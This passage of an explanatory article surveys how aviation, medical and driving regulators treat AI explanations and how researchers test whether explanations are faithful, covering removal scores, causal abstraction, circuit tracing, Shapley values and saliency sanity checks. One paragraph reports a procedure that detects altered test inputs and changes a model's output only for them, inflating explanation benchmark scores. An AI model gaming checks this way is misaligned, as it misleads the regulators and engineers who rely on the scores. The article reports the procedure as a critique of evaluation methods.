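For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025. According to the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, the draft proposes telling users what the model does and doesn't do, which patients it is for, what inputs it expects, how well it performs, including in subgroups, where it is known to fail, and how its developers update it. This information describes the model in general, so a radiologist could learn that the classifier often misses small tumours, but not why it gave today's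 scan a probability of 90 per cent. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covers the year that ended on 30 September 2026, includes the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority of two lists of planned documents. Even the final version would be a non-binding recommendation.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors and has two articles on explanation. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For an X-ray classifier, that organisation is usually a hospital. The system must come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logs.

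The instructions must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose classifier outputs only a probability therefore has no such means to describe, and Article 13 doesn't expressly require the developer to add one. If the classifier also produces saliency maps, the requirement for correct information ought to prevent the developer from overstating what they show, but the article doesn't set out how anyone would check this.

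Article 86 goes further and gives individuals a right to an explanation. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic devices are instead high-risk because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess them. A patient whose tumour the classifier missed would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86.

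Data-protection law comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Both the EU and the UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025, *Explain Yourself*). In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit assessment, that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a convincing but invented reason would not be enough. But the right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement, so it would rarely help a patient whose scan a clinician has also read.

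As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies its high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposes postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 13 did not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026. Cars and aircraft come under the Act only indirectly, through their own safety legislation, so EASA is drafting separate specifications.

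### Records instead of reasons on the road

On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the rules come in two parallel texts because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding where authorities approve vehicles before sale, as in the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide whether and how to turn it into national rules. Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that can ask a human to take over.

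Under the rules, a manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and support the argument with simulation, track tests and real driving. The rules set no fixed performance figures. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, which addresses the worry that a simulator may leave out conditions that cause camera errors.

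Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the design domain among the events to report. Each vehicle must carry a data storage system, and its logs should be auditable and help establish who was responsible for an incident.

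Neither account lists a duty to explain why a car acted as it did. The summary of the proposed regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes the same elements (safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring) and also lists no such duty. If a car hits a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the manufacturer has to report the collision and the data have to be available, but these accounts mention no duty to find out how the network classified the pedestrian.

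What investigators could learn by themselves depends on what the car stores. With the camera images and the exact version of the software, they could replay the approach to the junction and test whether the network would have stopped for a person in brighter clothes. If the car logged only its speed and the moment it braked, they could establish what happened and perhaps who was in control, but they would learn almost nothing about the cause inside the network.

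A manufacturer can still choose to include explanations in its safety case, for instance to argue that the model reacts to pedestrians and not just to the painted crossing. The assessor would then have to decide whether the explanation is true, as an aviation authority does under EXP-17.

More detailed requirements may follow. Sandhu and colleagues expected a guidance document on interpreting the rules later in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

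| Sector and rule | Audience | Required content | Test of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA's 2024 concept paper | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Documented explanation methods, confidence levels, recorded data | None |
| Aviation: EASA's 2024 concept paper | Pilots, controllers | Clear, relevant and timely explanations of outputs | EXP-17 requires validity but gives no method |
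| Medicine: US exemption for decision support | Clinicians | Basis of each recommendation | Clinicians check the advice, not the computation |
| Medicine: EU AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and other users | Correct instructions for interpreting outputs | None for explanations |
| Driving: UN rules of June 2026 | Authorities, investigators | Safety case, incident reports, stored data | None; summaries list no duty to explain |

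## What makes an explanation faithful

On a strict reading of EASA's objective EXP-17, a valid explanation must be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They point out that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the computation well enough to compare it with the explanation wouldn't need the explanation.

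### A true account of a bad model

A hospital that treats many cancer patients might have an X-ray machine that prints a small marker in the corner of every image. A classifier trained on images from this and other hospitals could then learn to raise the probability of a tumour whenever the marker appears. "The probability is 90 per cent mainly because of the marker" would be a faithful explanation, although it gives no medical reason to suspect a tumour. A description of an irregular shadow in the left lung would be more convincing and might even be right about the patient, but it would be unfaithful if the shadow had no effect on the output.

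A faithful explanation can therefore describe a bad model, and it is most valuable then because it reveals the fault. The story about the shadow is plausible, the usual term for an explanation that people find persuasive. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that after-the-fact justifications can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they imitate human reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations. Nor should the tests compare explanations with the reasons that experts consider correct, since a model may not use the reasons it should.

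How well an explanation agrees with people can differ greatly from how faithful it is to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models, contains seven sets of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. In one set, the task is to determine from a clinical trial report whether a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not change some outcome. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each report by attention weight, a number inside the network that sets how much a word contributes to a later step. This ranking agreed with the human markings far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014), but deleting its top words lowered the model's confidence no more than deleting random words did. A ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word, agreed with the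 markings hardly better than chance, yet deleting its top words did lower the model's confidence slightly. The model was not very good at the task, so the exact figures don't matter much.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, ignore the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. A trial in which radiologists do better with explanations therefore shows only that the explanations help them. The same highlights would mislead an engineer looking for faults in the model.

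Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Subhash and colleagues note that users expect this because they apply what they learned from one case to the next. But if a system attaches "the model used the lungs" to every scan, that explanation is perfectly stable and may be false every time. And if faint noise makes the network switch from using a shadow to using the marker, a faithful explanation has to change too.

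Completeness means an explanation leaves out nothing that mattered. "The marker raised the probability" can be true even if the shadow raised it as well, but it becomes unfaithful when someone presents it as the whole reason. An explanation should therefore state whether it is meant to be complete. Subhash and colleagues also ask whether explanations are equally good for different groups. A method could be faithful for most patients but often wrong for children, which an average score would not show.

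### Three assumptions and the case for degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing them:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

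None of these is true in general. A network that reproduced an ACAS Xu table perfectly would give the same advice, but it would compute each score by multiplying and adding instead of looking it up. The X-ray classifier could give two similar scans the same probability, one because of the marker and the other because of a shadow. Independence fails whenever the effect of one feature depends on another.

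The assumptions can still help researchers spot suspicious explanations. If a method gives very different explanations for the same output on two nearly identical scans, it probably isn't describing the network. Researchers had mostly used such tests to find counterexamples, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail eventually. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. A method might be faithful enough for some tasks or regions of the input space but not others.

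The argument doesn't fully hold, because an explanation can leave out detail without introducing errors. "This network outputs the larger of its two inputs" could be true of every input, although it omits all the weights. But nobody has found an exact and readable summary of a large trained network, so the practical advice still holds. Measuring faithfulness by input region also suits safety regulation. If an explanation of a sign detector is accurate in daylight but poor in fog, engineers can use it in a safety case for daylight only.

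### Removing the cited features

The most common tests remove parts of the input and run the model again. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its own answer on the full input x, and let r be the features that the explanation cites. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the cited features produced the output, removing them should lower its probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those features should hardly lower the probability, so, confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good. For the X-ray classifier, covering the marker might reduce the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, and covering everything else might reduce it only to 0.85. The explanation "the marker" would then score well on both measures, with 0.60 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency.

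Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even for a model with two inputs. For example, f = x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1, the explanation is "x₁", and removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing x₁ leaves (0,1), and keeping only x₁ leaves (1,0). The output is still 1 in both cases, so both scores are 0, which is the best possible sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness. With AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, both scores are 1, which is the worst possible sufficiency but the best possible comprehensiveness.

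| Model, at input (1,1) | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Sufficiency (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |

Listing both features gets perfect scores for either model, which is a more serious problem than the contradiction. Suppose x₁ is a red light, x₂ is a pedestrian on the crossing, and an output of 1 means braking. If the light is green and a pedestrian is crossing, the OR model brakes but the AND model drives on. If the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, "the red light and the pedestrian" scores perfectly for both models, but we can't tell from it which model is in the car, because a list of features leaves out how the model combines them.

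Removing features can also create inputs unlike any in the network's training data. In the OR example, 0 means that a feature is absent, and the model handles that normally. But a potassium level of 0 describes a patient who could not be alive, rather than one whose level is unknown. Setting the distance to 0 in ACAS Xu puts the two aircraft in the same place. Covering the marker in an X-ray with a black rectangle adds sharp edges to the image. If the output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the strange input, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

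Testers can fill the gap with an average value or one from another real case, but this can still produce odd combinations, and the score then depends on the filler. They can also retrain the network on data with the features removed, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR, an existing method that does this, but chose not to retrain. Retraining produces a different network, which may not rely on the same features. If the marker always appears with a printed date, a network that used only the marker can learn to use the date instead. Its accuracy will then not fall, so the marker will look unimportant even though the original network relied on it alone.

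A developer can even exploit the fact that the altered inputs look unusual. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects inputs with words removed and changes the model's output only for those inputs. On the clinical-trial texts, it raised the comprehensiveness score of the attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's performance on ordinary texts stayed the same. The score for explanations made of random words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. An authority that accepted a high score as proof of validity could therefore approve random explanations. Deliberate cheating may be unlikely, but a developer who tunes a system to score well could end up with something similar.

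### Predicting the output for changed inputs

A different kind of test measures whether the explanation lets someone predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. It is better to have them guess the output for a changed input, because otherwise the explanation can give away the answer, as "the image shows a tumour" does.

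The score is the share of changed inputs for which the person's guess matches the model's output. Testers should compare it with the score of people who saw no explanation, since many outputs are easy to guess without one. Unlike the removal scores, this test distinguishes OR from AND. In the braking example, someone who hears "the red light" will wrongly predict that the OR model drives on when a pedestrian crosses at a green light, while someone who hears "either one is enough" will get all four combinations right.

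The result depends partly on who makes the predictions. A radiologist who hears that the classifier used a shadow will fill in the rest from medical knowledge, and may predict the classifier's output well only because it agrees with radiologists on the test cases. The result also depends on which changes the testers make to the images. If they never cover the marker, a false explanation based on the shadow may pass the test.

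If the explanation is itself a small program, a computer can run it and measure how often its outputs agree with the network's, a rate usually called fidelity. This takes less effort and doesn't depend on people, but it measures only behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. Two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently.

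For some safety purposes, only the network's behaviour matters. Engineers who want to merge the sign detector's test conditions may not care how the network ignores the time of day, as long as it does. But an explanation checked only against behaviour is also subject to the 3/p rule. If it correctly predicts the network's behaviour on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the explanation fails less than once in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. To learn more without further tests, they need evidence about the network's computation.

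### Matching interventions

The most exact standard, causal abstraction, treats an explanation as a simpler causal model of the network. Each variable in the simpler model corresponds to a group of neurons, and the explanation is faithful if changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change to its neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that networks suit this standard unusually well, because engineers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with every molecule in a storm.

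An interchange intervention can test an explanation such as "the network detects red lights and pedestrians separately, and brakes if it detects either". Engineers run the network on a scene with a pedestrian and a green light and record the outputs of the neurons that supposedly represent pedestrians. They then run it on an empty road with a green light, but overwrite those neurons' outputs with the recorded values. If the explanation is right, the network will brake even though the road is empty. If it doesn't brake, either those neurons don't represent pedestrians or the network doesn't use them in the stated way. This method also reduces the problem of strange inputs, since each set of recorded values comes from a real scene, although the combination may still be new to the network.

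Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example. The input is four shapes, and the task is to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. A simple program does this in three steps:

1. It checks whether the first two shapes are the same.
2. It checks whether the last two are the same.
3. It outputs "true" if those two results agree.

For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If that result replaces the first result in the original run, both results are "no match" and the output becomes "true". Copying over the values of the four neurons that hold the first result should therefore switch the network's output to "true" as well. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand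 so that it carried out these steps, and checked with code that every possible swap had the same effect in the network as in the program. The program is an exactly faithful explanation of the network, even though it leaves out nearly all the detail.

Trained networks rarely match so neatly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = number of swaps after which both give the same output ÷ number of swaps tried

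An IIA of 1 means that the program and the network responded the same way to every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that an approximate match can still be a genuine explanation. Geiger and colleagues add that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the use, and that safety may require a perfect match on some ranges of inputs. Because IIA is an average, a high score can be misleading. An explanation of a driving model with an IIA of 0.99 might fail only on swaps between foggy scenes, where a wrong explanation matters most. A tester can instead report the worst result or give foggy scenes more weight.

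A high IIA may also come from the mathematical function used to translate neurons' values into variables. In a trained network, a variable often corresponds to a pattern spread across many neurons, so researchers search for a function that extracts it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if this function can be as complicated as one likes. Roughly, as long as the neurons' values determine the input, a powerful enough function can recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself, in which case the supposed explanation describes the function and not the network.

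Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. They tested language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With flexible translations, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent. On the task with pairs of shapes, networks with random parameters reached more than 80 per cent. Restricting the translation to simple linear functions avoids the problem, but researchers will then miss anything that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Models needed simpler translations as their training progressed, which suggests that the method does detect something real. An IIA figure is still weak evidence unless it comes with a description of the translation and the result for an untrained network.

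### Features and circuits inside a network

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, built from simpler parts, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. Before researchers can test such an explanation, they have to find variables in the network that have a recognisable meaning. Single neurons are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things.

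A common way to address this is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the original network's internal values as a combination of patterns called features. If a layer has d neurons with values x, the autoencoder learns a dictionary D of m features, with m > d, and finds strengths z such that x ≈ Dz. Training forces most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any input. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing. The difference between x and Dz is the part of the layer's activity that the dictionary does not capture.

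Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used this method to decompose the internal values of a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They judged the resulting features by how well the features correlated with medical labels, how concentrated their responses were, and whether another AI model could name them. By these measures, the features were easier to interpret than the original neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports features that correspond to parts of the anatomy in models trained on unlabelled images. These results are good evidence of what the networks represent, but they don't show which features the networks use to make a prediction. A classifier could have a clear feature for the left lung and still base its tumour probability on the marker.

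The missing step is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a network that classifies images of aircraft, also notes that a feature may respond most strongly to a very coherent set of pictures, such as tail fins, without influencing the network's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) sets out to test whether features match visible objects and the car's motion, and whether they can alter the model's behaviour. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies a version of the method in which each feature must be a mixture of values that occur in real data, which should help keep the features close to states the network actually enters.

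A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), most researchers find circuits by intervening on each connection separately and keeping those that matter. This is very slow for large models, so faster methods estimate the effects from gradients. Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring the circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network.

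Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) combines features and circuits in an 18-layer language model. The researchers trained a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a large part of each layer. They substituted it into the model to make a "replacement model", then drew graphs of how its features affect one another and the output. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary, also titled *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model chose the same most likely next word as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. For the other half, even a perfect explanation of the replacement would explain a model that makes a different prediction.

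The graphs partly deal with this by including the error. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes an open-source version of the method in which "error nodes" stand for whatever the readable features miss. These nodes can affect the output, but nobody can interpret them. The method also holds fixed the attention patterns that determine how information moves between words, so a graph doesn't explain why information moved as it did. Users can set features to new values and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. A graph that passes this test is good evidence about one prompt. A safety case for a car would need much more, because a missed pedestrian might depend on the part that the error nodes cover.

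### Faithful at which level?

The complete list of a network's weights and operations is a perfectly faithful explanation, and nobody can use it. Anything shorter leaves something out. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe the choice as a trade-off that minimises a weighted sum:

total cost = mismatch with the model + weight × size of the explanation

How much weight to give brevity relative to faithfulness depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for a fault will accept a long explanation if it closely matches the model, while a clinician deciding whether to trust one output will usually want a shorter one.

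Whether an explanation is faithful is a matter of fact, not taste, as a small example from Geiger and colleagues shows. A network receives two positive numbers, a and b. Its three neurons compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and a + b, and its output is half their total. For 7 and 4, the neurons give 3, 0 and 11, and half of 14 is 7. The network always outputs the larger number. One faithful explanation lists these calculations. Another is that the network determines which number is larger and outputs it. Geiger and colleagues derive the second from the first in three steps. They ignore the third neuron, treat the other two as a single variable, and reduce that variable to a yes or no. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. The explanation that the network outputs the first number is false at any level, although it gives the right answer for 7 and 4.

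More detail can even mislead. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, "because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Likewise, "the car braked because of a pedestrian in a blue coat" would be a bad explanation if the coat's colour made no difference. An explanation has the right level of detail when changing the cause it states would change the output.

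Faithfulness depends on the level of description, but once someone has chosen the level, whether the explanation is faithful is a question of fact. An applicant could meet the strict reading of EXP-17 by stating the level and then showing that interventions at that level have the predicted effects.

### Several explanations of one network

Even at a fixed level, more than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in many ways. A program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to list all its possible circuits and ask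 which of these methods it used.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 interpretations of what its neurons did, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for matching neurons, they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different neurons.

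The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. They couldn't list every circuit in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they showed that if the network has any valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

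Part of the reason is that the test for circuits is weak. It checks whether a circuit works alone, which is the sufficiency test applied to neurons instead of inputs. If a network computes the same thing in two places, either place is sufficient, just as either input is in the OR example. Stricter tests can help choose between circuits. In a toy case in the forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity, but one scored highest on two further measures, completeness and independence. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

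It is debatable whether this matters. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation might be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Schuster and Boge welcome several explanations of the same thing when they serve different purposes. This is reasonable for the network that picks the larger number, because its two explanations are compatible. It is less reassuring when explanations contradict each other, because those that match on every tested input may differ on the next one. For example, two explanations of a sign detector might fit the tests equally well, but one implies that the detector still works with the lamp off and the other implies that it fails.

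Schuster and Boge count agreement between explanation methods as a reason for trust, but they warn that all the methods may give the same wrong answer. For example, three methods that all black out parts of an image could each attribute the effect of the black patches to what was underneath. They therefore want researchers to check first that each method gives consistent results on closely related cases. For the lamp, the more direct solution is to run the network on an input for which the rival explanations predict different outputs.

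## Explanations that mark the inputs that mattered

Most explanations of neural networks are attributions, which give each input feature a score for how much it supposedly contributed to the output. In an image, the features are usually pixels, and software overlays their scores on the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Radiology software often shows these maps to clinicians. The common methods all work on a trained network without retraining it, which is a large part of their appeal. But they compute quite different things and can give the same pixel different scores.

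### How four methods compute a score

The simplest method measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. With the weights held fixed, backpropagation computes this as the gradient ∂S/∂x, where x is the pixel's value and S is the score for a class such as "tumour". A colour image has three values per pixel, and according to *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, software usually keeps the largest of the three gradients, which leaves one number per pixel.

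A gradient is accurate for tiny changes but can mislead about larger ones. If a printed marker has already pushed the tumour score as high as it will go, slightly dimming the marker barely changes the score, so its gradient is close to zero even if removing the marker would halve the score. Integrated Gradients, a variant, addresses this by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two images. The resulting pixel scores depend on which baseline the user picks.

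Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last of their filtering layers holds a stack of small grids, and each grid records where in the image a certain learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM turns them into a heat map in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. It averages the gradients within each grid, which gives one weight per grid.
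3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the image.

A typical grid has 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a small tumour can fit inside a single cell.

LIME needs only the network's outputs. It might divide an X-ray into 50 patches, make several hundred copies with random patches greyed out, and run the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one coefficient per patch, and gives more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients are the attributions. A coefficient of 0.3 for the patch with the marker means that, in the fitted sum, showing that patch adds 0.3 to the probability of a tumour.

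SHAP borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the n features. Let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. An easier way to think about it is to imagine someone revealing the features one by one in random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the expected output at the moment when feature i appears. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

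With 50 patches there are more than a quadrillion sets, so the SHAP software has to estimate the values from a sample of them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared these estimates with the true values for a class of models that allows an exact calculation. The estimates and the true values almost never ranked the features in the same order.

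### A red light with a score of zero

Exact Shapley values can mislead too. Suppose a car brakes with a force between 0 and 4, depending on whether the light is red and whether a pedestrian is crossing:

| Light | Pedestrian | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No | 0 |
| Green | Yes | 4 |
| Red | No | 3 |
| Red | Yes | 3 |

The numbers are rescaled from an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). All four situations are equally likely. The car meets a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, and brakes with force 3. The red light alone determines that output, because at a red light the force is 3 with or without a pedestrian.

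The average force is 2.5 when neither feature is known, 3 when only the red light is known, 3.5 when only the pedestrian is known, and 3 when both are. With two features, each order of revealing them has a weight of one half:

- red light: ½ × (3 − 2.5) + ½ × (3 − 3.5) = 0
- pedestrian: ½ × (3.5 − 2.5) + ½ × (3 − 3) = 0.5

An accident investigator who read these scores would conclude that the car ignored the light and braked for the pedestrian, when it did the reverse.

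The arithmetic is correct. A red light raises the expected force if nothing else is known, but lowers it if there is a pedestrian, because this car brakes harder for pedestrians at a green light. The two effects cancel, so the red light scores exactly zero. Shapley values measure how the features moved the output away from its average, but people read them as a list of what the output depended on. The exact zero is a coincidence of the numbers, but the wrong ranking is not, since the pedestrian's score would still be more than six times the size of the red light's if the 4 in the table were anything between 3.8 and 4.2. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with smooth, continuous outputs that have the same fault. It is harder to establish how often it occurs in large trained networks, because that requires first working out which features determined the output.

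### Features that guarantee the output

Formal explanations replace the scores with a guarantee. A set of features is sufficient if every possible input with the same values for those features gets the same output. A formal explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature that appears in no such set is irrelevant to that output. In the braking example, the only formal explanation is "the light was red", so the pedestrian is irrelevant.

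Formal explanations also distinguish the OR model from the AND model, which a list of features alone could not do. When the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, the OR model has two formal explanations, one for each feature, because either feature is enough on its own. The AND model has a single explanation that contains both.

Létoffé and colleagues combine the two ideas. They keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, which gives the red light a score of 1 and the pedestrian 0. They compared the top five features under the new scores and under SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1. The mean similarity was 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises and 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is fair for the digits but too strong for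 the smallest models. For complex models, their software checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee does not extend beyond that sample.

Guaranteeing that a set of features is sufficient takes a lot of computation, because a computer has to rule out a counterexample among all the inputs that share those features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so the time that every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies this task as Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks with several layers, which computer scientists believe puts it beyond NP. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which people can read, and is easy only for very simple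 models such as a single weighted sum.

An option that takes less computation is to start with every feature fixed, free them one at a time, and keep a feature free if the output is still guaranteed. No feature can be dropped from the resulting set without losing the guarantee, though a smaller set may exist. This takes one check per feature, and each check is still hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that even if the set only has to preserve the output with a certain probability over a given dataset, no fast algorithm can find one for a single network output unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

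The method is feasible for small networks. *VeriX* (2022) applies it to a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from its proper line on a taxiway, using images of only 27 × 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing. Each explanation is a set of pixels. If those pixels stay the same and all the others change by up to 5 per cent, the estimate is guaranteed to stay within an acceptable margin. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a successor that finds smaller sets in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the search by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

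Such a guarantee covers images that nobody has tested, but very few useful ones. It applies only to images that match the original exactly at the fixed pixels, and almost no other photograph of a taxiway would. Snow or a hard shadow also changes many pixels by far more than 5 per cent.

### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the map each time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however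 much of the network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and involves no learning.

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But in a map of a bird photograph, the bird was still visible after several more stages of randomization, so someone judging the map by eye would have thought it still described a working classifier.

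In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, although the network had learned no general connection between the shapes and their labels. The equivalent in radiology would be a map that convincingly marks the lungs for a network trained on random diagnoses. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed these tests had done very well on other measures of quality.

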